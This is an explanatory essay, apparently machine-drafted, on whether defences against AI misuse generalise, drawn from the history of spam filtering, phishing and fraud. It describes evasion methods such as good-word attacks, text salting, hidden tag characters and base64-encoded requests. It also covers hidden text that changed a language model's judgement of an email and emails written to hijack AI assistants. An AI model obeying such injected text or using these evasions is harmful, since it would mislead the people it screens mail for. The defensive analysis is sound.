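# Do defences against AI misuse generalise? Evidence from spam, phishing and fraud

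## What it means for a defence against misuse to generalise

Defences against misuse are measures that companies, governments and ordinary users take to stop people from using a technology to do deliberate harm. Email providers build them against spam, banks against card fraud, and AI companies against customers who want help with a scam or a weapon. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Nobody has settled how far the work of stopping one misuse helps with the next.

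A point defence targets one kind of misuse or one technique. Blocking a nuisance caller's number, for example, stops calls only from that number. A structural defence changes the rules, protocol or costs of a system so that an attack fails or becomes expensive without anyone judging individual messages or requests. For example, a daily limit on cash withdrawals caps what a thief can take with a stolen card, and the bank doesn't have to work out who is using it. A classifier is a program that scores an item, such as an email or a request to a chatbot, as abusive or acceptable. The most familiar example is the spam filter. Patching means updating a classifier whenever attackers find a way round it.

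Convergence means that defences against different misuses come to share mechanisms, data or infrastructure, so that each new misuse is easier to counter. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, are an example. *Spam and Online Fraud*, a chapter of an online textbook on how platforms fight abuse, lists them among the protections against automated password guessing. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the US government's portal for public comments also added CAPTCHAs, partly because a Harvard student had used the language model GPT-2 in 2019 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Fragmentation is the opposite, where each new misuse or evasion needs its own defence and little carries over. YouTube, for example, has separate rules for spam videos, the sale of likes and subscribers, spam comments and repetitive comments. Displacement happens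 when blocked attackers move to another method, target or channel, as when a thief passes over a bicycle with a heavy lock and takes the one beside it.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide a misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, someone acquires the capabilities, which include things other than AI. For example, a design for a toxin harms no one until someone obtains the ingredients. Second, the misuse causes harm, for instance by putting a false message in front of a reader. The third stage is the response, which may mean punishment, compensation or new rules. A defence can interrupt the chain at any stage.

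Spear phishing, for example, tailors a deceptive message to one person and usually uses the name of someone that person trusts, whereas ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message in the hope that some will hand over a password. Tailoring a message used to take hours of research, but language models have removed most of that labour. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared messages from human experts with fully automated ones. In the control group 12% of recipients clicked, compared with 54% for both the experts and the automated system. The study had only 101 participants across four groups, so the experts and the automated system may not be equally effective, but their lead over the control group is hard to attribute to the small sample. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language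 Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) had 7,700 participants. Personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to a summary by the security-training company Phishing Tackle.

Someone could stop a campaign like this at five points: the model that writes the message, the account the attacker uses to reach the model, the channel that carries the message, the target who reads it, and the payment at the end. This division is finer than Anderljung and Hazell's three stages, but most of the defences below come from their discussion of the same example.

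A developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The models gave relatively little help beyond what the web already offers, unless the user worked hard to get round the safeguards. This result conflicts less with the phishing experiments than it first appears to, because Mai and colleagues measured advice, whereas a phisher mostly wants text written cheaply. Refusal is less reliable against that kind of request. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a spear-phishing email can look just like a marketing email, and that a determined attacker can retrain a model to produce it anyway. Some researchers doubt that safety can be a property of the model at all.

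At the account level, an AI company can log suspicious requests and investigate customers who repeatedly produce text that could be used for phishing. A long record gives the company more evidence than any single email could. However, this defence depends on the attacker needing an account, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model without one.

The channel is the mail system, where a provider can flag a sender whose address closely resembles one in the recipient's contact list. This check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Anderljung and Hazell suspect that ignoring authorship may be a more robust strategy than trying to detect AI-written text. Detection looked weak when they wrote, as a detector that OpenAI released in 2023 recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

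An employer can protect the target by restricting sensitive files to a few people and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens them, so that deceiving one employee is not enough. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute behind the experiment with 7,700 participants, recommends planning for personalised phishing to eventually capture some accounts. A bank can protect the payment by holding a first transfer to an unknown recipient for a day. The law can give financial institutions a motive to invest in security. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act does this by letting cardholders contest unauthorised charges above $50.

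*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this sequence in two. Measures at the model and the account change what AI can do or who can use it. The paper calls all later measures adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given AI capability while taking its spread as fixed. Adaptation can involve avoiding the harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. Against spear phishing, a company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train employees to spot suspect messages, and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files lose value.

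Their argument for this shift is based on falling costs. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards installed by a few careful developers therefore cover a shrinking share of the tools attackers can use. Attackers can also get around those safeguards by stealing the model or by using jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what it should refuse. The idea has since appeared in developers' own plans, such as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which includes "societal readiness" among its measures against misuse.

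The case against relying on the model is stronger than the case that adaptation works. Bernardi and colleagues do not argue for the merits of their particular examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on how well adaptation measures perform against AI risks. Adaptation can also be narrow even though it acts late in the chain, as when staff are taught to recognise one style of phishing email.

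### Why attackers adapt and filters err

Suppose an attacker spends $300 sending 10,000 messages at three cents each, and a filter stops all but 100. If one reader in twenty falls for the message, the attacker gets five victims at $60 each. If the attacker then finds a wording that the filter stops only half the time, 5,000 messages arrive, 250 people fall for them, and the cost per victim drops to $1.20. This gives the attacker a strong reason to look for such a wording, and testing a candidate on a hundred addresses costs only $3. When the defender patches the filter, the search starts again. A charge of ten cents a message would raise the cost of the campaign to $1,300 whatever its wording, but honest senders would have to pay it too.

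False positives, legitimate items that a filter wrongly blocks, limit how strict the filter can be. Suppose a filter correctly judges 99.9% of spam and 99.9% of legitimate email. *Spam and Online Fraud* cites an estimate that 45.6% of email is spam, so a billion emails would contain 456 million spam messages and 544 million legitimate ones. The filter would let through 456,000 spam messages and block 544,000 legitimate ones. Despite these million errors, it would remove nearly 840 spam messages for every legitimate one it blocked, a trade-off most people would accept.

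The same filter is much less useful against spear phishing, because the attacks are rarer. If one message in 100,000 is an attack, a billion messages contain 10,000 attacks. The filter catches 9,990 of them but also blocks about a million honest messages, roughly a hundred for each attack it catches. A filter that succeeds against a common abuse may therefore not be worth using against an uncommon one, even if it is just as accurate.

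Real detectors also fall well short of 99.9%. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) measured how often various systems flagged harmless requests to a chatbot. GPT-4, when simply asked whether each request was harmful, flagged 1.5% of them, and NVIDIA's specialised tool NeMo flagged 18.9%. Newer models have overtaken those tested, but a 1.5% rate would mean 15 million wrong flags on a billion harmless requests.

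Anderljung and Hazell put the same problem into a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A result above 1 means that the defence prevents more harm than the value it destroys. With the spear-phishing numbers, the first ratio is about 1 to 100,000, the third is 999, and the last is 1 because the filter blocks whatever it catches. The product exceeds 1 only if the average phishing message does more than about 100 times as much harm as the average honest email does good, which may well be true. Anderljung and Hazell were more pessimistic about filters on prompts for image generators, expecting many more false positives than true ones. A crude filter could block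 a request that mentions "breast stroke" and allow one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

### Three tests

Spam filters, chip cards and safeguards on chatbots have little in common as engineering, but three questions apply to all of them.

A defence that generalises should keep working when attackers change technique. Several of the specialised tools that Mariaccia and colleagues tested recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed harmful requests in base64, a standard way of recoding text. A rule that two people must approve every large payment meets this standard more easily, because rewording an email does not remove the need for a second person.

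A defence has reach if it carries over to other misuses. The two-person rule stops both a fake invoice and a phone call in which someone imitates the boss's voice, but it is useless against bulk advertising or the theft of a customer database. A defence can therefore be robust within one kind of fraud without reaching beyond it. It can also have reach without being robust, as when a CAPTCHA protects both a login page and a comment form until attackers learn to solve it.

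Judging whether a defence generalises requires knowing how much effort or money attackers need to get round it, and where they go next. Nelly Agbogu, a Nigerian businesswoman with more than 200,000 Instagram followers, found scammers using her name and photographs to sell fake investments. *Spam and Online Fraud* reports that she flagged 50 accounts to Facebook, that 28 were still active in June 2020, and that new ones appeared as soon as she reported an old one. To replace a removed account, the scammers needed little more than the time to register again. Even when a defence makes one route harder, attackers may switch to another, as card fraudsters did once chips made cards hard to copy. A bank or platform that counts only the attacks on its own channel will record a success whether the attackers stopped or moved elsewhere.

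### Two expectations

People who expect convergence can point to the history of spam. *Spam and Online Fraud* calls it the original trust-and-safety problem and traces many later methods to it; spam was the first abuse that users could report and the first that platforms fought with machine learning. Attackers also share resources. The chapter reports that a few hundred groups send more than 80% of spam and that most cybercrime depends on a small number of hosting companies that ignore complaints, so pressure on a shared supplier could hurt many schemes at once. More recently, Mariaccia and colleagues found that general-purpose language models with a one-line instruction outscored the specialised detectors they tested on a benchmark covering 11 categories of harm, which suggests that a defender may not need a separate tool for each. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*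 similarly says that AI has made phishing more effective but the defences remain largely the same.

The opposite expectation is that the number of defences will keep growing. The chapter that describes the common ancestry of these methods also advises every company to write policy around specific abuses, because spammers adapt to the features of each platform. A detector that works from a library of known attack patterns does not by itself recognise new ones, and *Magnet* (2026) reports this limitation of its own method. New capabilities also bring misuses with little in common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA order screening for biological attacks, multi-factor login for cyberattacks, and labels that disclose the origin of synthetic media. Its measures for all risks are public education, audits, incident response and insurance, most of which act only indirectly on any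 particular attack. Someone who expects convergence would answer that different rules can run on the same systems for accounts, logs and reports. The two sides then disagree about how much of the cost comes from those systems and how much from the rules.

Who gets protected depends partly on whether defences generalise, a concern that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) raised. Governments and large corporations can pay for their own defences, but small firms, poorer states and individuals need protection that is cheap or built into products they already use. If every attack requires a tailored defence, each one takes time and specialists to develop, and they are badly placed to pay for that work. General defences spread more easily. For example, a single way to authenticate any recording would be more useful than separate methods for photographs,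 video and audio. However, the likeliest suppliers of general defences are large technology companies, as with Gmail's spam filter, and relying on them concentrates data and power.

Brundage and colleagues expected defenders to succeed where solutions are visible, need little new coordination and suit the incentives companies already have. They were less hopeful about manipulation, because they thought people would be much harder to secure than computers. Spear phishers manipulate a person to get into a computer, so defenders can choose whether to protect the person or the computer.

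## Spam filters, from keyword rules to sender reputation

*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) dates the first reported case of spam to 1978, when the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer system to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Every spam filter since has had to predict whether the recipient wants a message, but the evidence used has changed. Engineers first used single words, then the machine that sent the message, then statistics over all the words in the message, and eventually the past behaviour of everything in it that they could identify.

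### Keyword rules and blocklists

A keyword rule blocks any message that contains a listed word or pattern. Such rules do surprisingly well at first. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months adding more rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

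Keyword rules also block legitimate mail in ways that nobody foresees. Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, recalls in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) that Gmail once discarded the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina because the end of her first name and the start of her surname spell "Viagra", a drug that spammers often sell. A rule written for English is also little use in Japanese, and spammers can easily get round a rule in any language by misspelling a word.

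Mail administrators therefore began to share lists of the internet addresses of machines that sent spam. Spamhaus is a well-known operator of these blocklists. Hearn says they worked better than keywords because each listing destroyed something the spammer had paid for. A listed machine could also no longer deliver any mail, whether advertisements or phishing, so one listing covered several misuses. However, the operators had to decide what counted as spam, and Hearn describes them as "judge, jury and executioner" over other people's mail. Many bulk mailers did not think they were spamming.

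Spammers responded with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that gave them thousands of unlisted addresses. Defenders then listed whole ranges of home internet addresses, since households rarely need to run their own mail servers. Botnets kept producing enormous volumes of spam, but Hearn calls it the easiest kind to filter and says he spent very little time on it. Another measure from this period was greylisting, in which a mail server refused the first delivery from a dubious machine and accepted a second attempt, which legitimate servers make automatically. Spammers could get around this by retrying once they noticed it, but Ferrara reports that it reduced early spam because they rarely did.

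### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian filter replaces hand-written rules with statistics from past mail. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that researchers presented the first papers on the idea in 1998, but that the better of the two filters caught only 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate messages. Graham's own filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. He trained and tested it on his own mail, and argued that everyone should have a personal filter of this kind.

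The filter first needs a spam probability for each word. Suppose a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones. Graham's formula is:

p = (b ÷ B) ÷ (b ÷ B + 2g ÷ G)

If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, p is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 2 × 0.005), or about 0.83. Graham doubled the weight of legitimate mail because he thought losing a real message was about ten times as bad as receiving spam. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could decide the result.

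When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

The filter sends any message that scores above 0.9 to the spam folder. The formula treats each word as independent evidence, which is why people call the method "naive" Bayes. Words tend to occur together, but this does little harm to the filter's accuracy.

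A very short advertisement might contain only three words that stand out: "promotion", "guarantee" and "prices". In Graham's mail, their spam probabilities were about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. These multiply to 0.912, and their complements (0.01, 0.02 and 0.06) multiply to 0.000012. The score is 0.912 ÷ 0.912012, or 99.999%, which makes the message 76,000 times as likely to be spam as not.

The spammer could add a few words that appear mostly in Graham's legitimate mail, such as "describe" and "continuation" (each with a spam probability of 0.01), "example" (about 0.03) and "programming" (about 0.05).

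| Words that the filter counts | Odds of spam | Score |
|---|---|---|
| promotion, guarantee, prices | 76,000 to 1 | 99.999% |
| the same, plus "describe" | 768 to 1 | 99.9% |
| the same, plus "example" | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| the same, plus "programming" | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| the same, plus "continuation" | 1 to 79 | 1.2% |

The third added word takes the message's spam score below the 90% threshold, and the fourth makes the message look entirely legitimate, even though it still contains the full sales pitch.

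Graham's answer was that the most innocent words differ from person to person, and a spammer does not know that he corresponds about programming languages. He called such words "a kind of password" for sending him mail. One advertisement did get past his filter because it mentioned Perl, Python and the name of a friend, but anyone else's filter would probably have caught it. He also expected misspellings to backfire. Hardly anyone but a spammer would write a drug's name with a zero in place of an "o", so that spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one.

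### The good-word attack

Most people never trained a personal filter. They used a webmail service, which had one filter for everybody, and a shared filter has a shared list of innocent words. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how easily a spammer could find them. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a method that also gives each word a weight but sets all the weights together so as to separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters add up evidence in the same way:

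log odds of spam = log (share of spam ÷ share of legitimate mail) + the sum, over all words, of log (frequency in spam ÷ frequency in legitimate mail)

In a naive Bayes filter, a word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative log-likelihood ratio, so it lowers the message's total score whatever else the message contains. An attacker only needs to add enough of these words to bring the total below the threshold.

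Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with random words. Common English words did better, but most of the lists required about a thousand or more of them. Lowd and Meek then looked for words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in a public archive of spam, which an attacker could do without access to either filter. With Reuters news articles as the sample of English, 112 such words were enough to get half of all blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. Against the maximum entropy filter, the best source was old discussion-group posts, and 149 words were needed.

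An attacker with an account on the service could do much better by sending test messages. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes one word at a time until a blocked message and an accepted one differ by a single word. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one by one, to the blocked message, which is only just over the spam threshold. Any word that gets it through is a good word. After an average of 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, the attacker had found good enough words that 59 sufficed against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. After 60,000 to 70,000 tests, 29 and 9 were enough. Maximum entropy took fewer words to defeat even though it had missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, so accuracy was a poor guide to how well a filter resisted attack.

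People disagreed about whether anyone could exploit this at scale. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions matched the products they sold: two that sold other kinds of filter said that added words defeated Bayesian filters, while one that sold a Bayesian filter, along with Graham, said they did not. After reviewing the experiments, he concluded that the attacks were real but either impractical or defeatable. His own earlier attack had needed 10,000 messages to one user to find a small set of useful words. It also relied on a hidden image that reported back when the user opened a message, so turning off remote images stopped it. He also tried flooding a filter with one-word spam to dilute its statistics, but 341,700 extra messages got only 101 more pieces of real spam delivered.

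Lowd and Meek found one effective remedy, which was to retrain the filter often. Their attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on a few thousand messages that included spam altered by the attacks, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. The test favoured the filters, because the new attacks drew on the same list of 1,000 words as the retraining data. Still, it shows why good words lose their effect, since a word that spammers overuse is no longer evidence that a message is legitimate. Retraining is a form of patching, though, and it works only if the defender is quicker than the spammers, which Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

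### Gmail's reputation scores

A provider that wants to retrain its filter quickly needs a lot of fresh mail and people to label it, and webmail companies had both. Gmail launched with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points for suspicious features, but Google soon built its own. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006), written by the engineer behind the new filter, describes a score for each sending domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Domains cost more to obtain than IP addresses and change less often. Gmail used two authentication methods, SPF and DomainKeys (a forerunner of today's DKIM), to check that a message really came from the domain it named, and made an informed guess when neither was available.

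Gmail scored each sender's reputation from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of the sender's mail that was not spam. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of Taylor's paper for a Linux users' group, describes the procedure with example thresholds of 5 and 80. Mail from a domain below 5 went to the spam folder, mail from a domain above 80 went to the inbox, and only mail from domains in between went to a statistical filter that analysed the words. Spammers' domains scored close to 0 and most others between 90 and 100, so the contents of most mail no longer decided where it went. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007), by Gmail's creator, gives eBay's reputation as 98.2, high enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

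The scores come from the "Report spam" and "Not spam" buttons and from the filter's own classifications. User reports carry much more weight, so they can correct the filter when it is wrong. Most of the evidence in a sender's favour comes from people opening a message and not reporting it. Hearn thinks relying on users' judgements also ended the persistent disputes over blocklists, because Google could define spam as "whatever our users say spam is", which gave bulk mailers little basis for arguing.

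Each score is a moving average, which means that recent mail counts for more than old mail. Google has not published its current formula, but a simple version would be:

new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × percentage of good mail in the latest batch

Suppose a domain with a score of 95 starts sending nothing but spam. After one update its score is 66.5, after two it is 46.6, and after nine it is below 4. Those nine updates take nine days if the provider updates once a day, or a minute and a half if it updates every ten seconds. Google's first version took hours to settle, and spammers tried to get their mail out before it caught up, so engineers replaced it with a system that recalculated scores continuously across data centres worldwide. Hearn says even three minutes would be too slow.

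Google then extended the scores from sending domains to other features of a message, such as the web domains in its links, and let the scores affect one another. If an unknown machine sends a link with a bad reputation, the machine gets a bad reputation too, and the next link it sends starts with a worse reputation as a result.

Evasion becomes more expensive when a bad score on one feature spreads to the others. A spammer might pay $10 for a new web domain and $20 for a new machine, and rewrite the message from scratch, but leave one odd formatting detail unchanged from the last campaign. The filter recognises the formatting and the bad score spreads to the domain and the machine, wasting the $30. Changing one feature costs little, or nothing in the case of wording, but changing them all at once is difficult, especially through a botnet, where the spammer has little control over the hijacked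 computers. If a spammer disguises each of ten features successfully nine times in ten, and the slips are independent, all ten disguises hold in only 35% of attempts. The spammer also doesn't know which features to disguise, because Google kept many of them secret.

Spammers also attacked the reports. Gmail accounts were free, so spammers opened them in bulk, sent themselves spam and marked it "Not spam". Google therefore had to build a second filter, for sign-ups, and between 2006 and 2010 much of its anti-spam work went into making fake accounts scarce and expensive.

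### The fight over links

Spammers can reword an offer endlessly, but they still have to give buyers a way to reach the shop. Hearn describes a years-long struggle over links. At first spammers used plain clickable links, and filters blocked any message containing a known spam link. Spammers then broke up the links and asked readers to reassemble them. This got past the filters, but many readers could not or would not do it, and profits fell.

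Spammers next bought domains by the thousand under cheap or free endings such as .cc. Filters lowered the reputation of the entire ending, which also affected honest sites that used it, and the companies that sold the domains began to crack down. When the cheap domains ran out, spammers turned to reputation hijacking, which means borrowing the reputation of a trusted site. They opened free blogs on Blogspot and LiveJournal and hid their links behind URL-shortening services. No filter could block all of Blogspot. Spammers also hacked ordinary websites, but this worked less well because a small site seldom appears in legitimate mail and so has little reputation to exploit.

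Large hosting companies responded by connecting their spam filters to their hosting services. Google's systems took down a blog page once its reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, and Hearn worked on a replacement that acted in real time.

Spammers borrowed sending addresses in the same way. Gmail left the user's internet address out of outgoing messages, so a spammer with a Gmail account could hide behind Google, which few other providers could realistically block. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes this as a consequence of authentication. As more providers checked where mail came from, spammers moved to services whose mail passed the check. Around mid-2010, when their own accounts were no longer profitable, some began to break into other people's accounts with stolen passwords and write to the owners' contacts. Hearn led the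 team that dealt with this, which took about two and a half years. It was a clear case of displacement, and the filter helped cause it because its scores made established accounts worth stealing.

### Neural networks and language models

Meanwhile, filters got better at analysing message content. Ferrara describes a progression from Bayesian filters through other statistical methods to neural networks, which learn combinations of features automatically and can also handle text hidden in images. Cisco has advertised a device as catching over 99.9% of spam with fewer than one false positive in a million. Outsiders cannot easily test such figures because providers keep their methods secret from competitors and spammers.

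Large language models can also explain why a message is suspicious. The system *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) passes an email to a model such as GPT-4 and prompts it for a verdict with reasons. GPT-4 detected a false "PayPal" whose first letter was Cyrillic and cited the substitution as a sign of phishing. Graham had expected misspellings to serve as evidence of spam in the same way. Even though the model can interpret the text, *ChatSpamDetector* names the sender's address, which lies outside the text, as the most important factor in judging whether an email is authentic.

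Attackers can use the same models. For Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers from Columbia and the University of Chicago examined unwanted mail from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors on the assumption that people had written the mail that predated ChatGPT, and these detectors classified about half of the spam as machine-written by the end of the period. As AI-written mail spreads, the mistakes that used to give phishing away are disappearing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing was closer in wording to legitimate email than older phishing was.

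Filters that judge wording do suffer from this. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint. In the broadest comparison, *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested five academic and five industrial detectors, and nine of the ten did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

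Some of that drop may reflect differences between the collections of emails. Two narrower tests by Chen and colleagues are harder to explain that way. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three methods, and the choice of method alone changed which messages the detectors caught. In the other, they kept the instructions fixed and changed the language model that wrote the emails. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing emails written by DeepSeek, while a much simpler detector caught 87.8%. A detector's record against one language model therefore predicts little about its record against another. However, these detectors mostly worked from the text, without the live reputation data that a large email provider has, so the results describe one layer of a modern filter rather than the chance that a phishing email reaches an inbox.

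### Two campaigns from 2026

Attackers are using innocent words again, in a new form. In July 2026 Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails since April that promised gift cards or expiring reward points and also contained text hidden from the recipient. The hidden text was made up of random stories and notes, full of words like "puppy", "training" and "book". Formatting commands shrank it to zero height or moved it about 10,000 pixels off the side of the screen. A program that reads the email's source code therefore finds a long harmless text with a short sales pitch in it.

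This technique, known as text salting, is the good-word attack with the good words hidden. Language models can now write different, sensible filler for every message at almost no cost. Lowd and Meek foresaw this in 2005, suggesting that a spammer might use a language model to disguise a word list. Attackers now also try to fool AI filters. The security group Cisco Talos gave the source of a phishing email to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and asked about the email's intent. A few hidden words changed the answer from "neutral" to "positive". In a second trial, hidden text changed the answer from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Two examples are too few to give a success rate, and Barracuda's million is a count of emails it detected, so it doesn't show how many got past anyone's filter.

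Cisco Talos recommends stripping out whatever the recipient cannot see before any filter reads the message. This would work whatever filler the spammer chose, so it is more robust than training a filter to treat "puppy" as suspicious. Hidden text is also evidence of spam in its own right because it is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, although honest marketing emails hide some text too, for example to fit different screen sizes.

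Microsoft described the second campaign in September 2026. Its researchers had been looking for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants, a form of prompt injection. Attackers can hide these instructions using "tag characters", an obscure set of character codes that mirror the ordinary alphabet but do not appear on screen. Microsoft's first search rule kept catching harmless messages with the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis contain tag characters. After excluding the flags, the researchers expected to find attacks on AI systems.

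Instead, they found ordinary phishing emails offering business loans. The senders had put an invisible character inside words that might give them away, so that "funding" reached the filter as "fun" and "ding" with the character in between. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Matches peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. Heavy use lasted until May 15, with a pause every weekend. On the first day the mail came from 148 domains with names like digitalcapitalboost and yourlocfunding, built from a small set of financial words. Most of it was sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation and valid authentication. Spammers had once used Blogspot and Gmail in the same way.

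According to Microsoft, layers of its filter that did not depend on the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers included the reputations of senders, domains and links, authentication checks, and classifiers that judge the text. Microsoft can also turn an email into an image and read the words from that, which removes the invisible characters. Microsoft, Barracuda and Cisco all sell email security, so they have an interest in showing that layered products work. The 99% figure also combines the layers, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much the reputations and the text classifiers each contributed. Even as a rough figure, it suggests that a new evasion technique did not need a new defence, because the phishers had changed the spelling but left most other features of their mail recognisable.

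### What carried over

The specific words that filters looked for generalised least. Lists of spam words went out of date whenever spammers changed their vocabulary, and by 2005 random dictionary words, once neutral filler, had become weak evidence that a message was spam.

The learning method lasted much longer. A provider can retrain the same algorithm for a new language or product, and Ferrara lists machine-learning filters for instant messages, search results, fake reviews and automated social media accounts. Only the procedure transfers, however, and each use needs its own labelled examples. Without them, a filter can fail badly on an abuse that looks closely related. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested four popular spam and phishing classifiers on emails written to hijack AI assistants, and the classifiers flagged between 5% and 9% of the emails.

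The best case for convergence is the pooled data and how quickly providers act on it. Taylor and colleagues describe one system that checks incoming, outgoing and internal mail for advertisements, phishing and viruses. Users report all of these with the same button, so reports of a new kind of unwanted message arrive before any engineer has named it. Google used reputation scores to close blog pages as well as to sort mail. On the three tests, reputation is robust because rewording a message does not restore a bad score, and it has reach because it does not depend on what the message is for. An attacker has to spend money or steal an account to get round it.

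The detailed accounts of Gmail come from people who built it, and none of them measured the effect of reputation separately from the text filters that ran beside it. More importantly, reputation depends on volume, because a provider has to let mail from an unknown source through to learn anything about it. It can recognise a million-message campaign within the first few thousand messages. But a spear phisher who sends one message from a colleague's hijacked account benefits from that account's excellent reputation, and the first report may come after the money has gone. Reputation, the method that did most against bulk spam, is therefore the least useful against the tailored attacks that language models have made easy to produce.

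### Who pays for pooled data

Scores of this kind favour very large providers. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees a new spam campaign within seconds, while a small one may see only three copies of it. Hearn thought Google's system was hard enough to run inside a single company and did not want to imagine building one outside. Google did not share its scores. In 2007 Buchheit hoped that it would publish them, and a SpamAssassin developer replied that he would love to use them because the only public equivalents were the old blocklists.

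The provider must also be able to read everyone's mail, including legitimate mail, because otherwise a wrongly blamed link or sender could never recover. End-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, prevents this. Hearn considered having each user's device examine the mail and send in a report, but spammers could submit fake reports of good mail, and the reports would still reveal who writes to whom and which links they exchange. Running the filter on the device would also show spammers exactly what they had to disguise. He saw no good solution, at least for email. Pooled data also attracts intelligence agencies. Hearn writes that documents from Edward Snowden showed American and British intelligence tapping the account-security system his team had built.

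Honest senders need time to earn a good score. Spamhaus advises email marketers that reputation is much easier to lose than to repair. This is deliberate, because otherwise a spammer could start afresh every week. A shop that sends its first newsletter has no history and may share a machine with somebody whose history is bad. When five large American internet providers planned in 2007 to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Buchheit defended reputation on behalf of such senders, arguing that a good one gave charities and start-ups the same thing for free. By 2009 most large providers used sender reputation, according to the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry body (MAAWG, 2009), so a sender with a poor score could find few large providers that ignored it.

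Gmail could credit a domain for good behaviour only if it could tell which mail really came from that domain. When Taylor wrote, Gmail could not do this for 26% of legitimate messages, even with informed guesses. Metro noticed that the paper did not explain what happened to those messages.

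## Email authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Because email was not built to show who sent a message, Gmail could not tie a quarter of legitimate messages to a domain in 2006. Three mechanisms now let a receiving server check the domain a message claims to come from. SPF lists the machines that may send a domain's mail, DKIM signs the message, and DMARC compares both results with the address the reader sees.

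### Why anyone could write any sender address

Mail servers pass messages to one another using SMTP, a protocol that dates from 1982 and had no built-in way to verify a sender (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023, *Lazy Gatekeepers*). A program delivering a message connects to the recipient's mail server and gives a return address, like the one on the outside of an envelope. It then sends the message itself, which has its own "From" line, like the letterhead inside. Readers normally see only the From line. The original protocol didn't require either address to be real, or the two to match.

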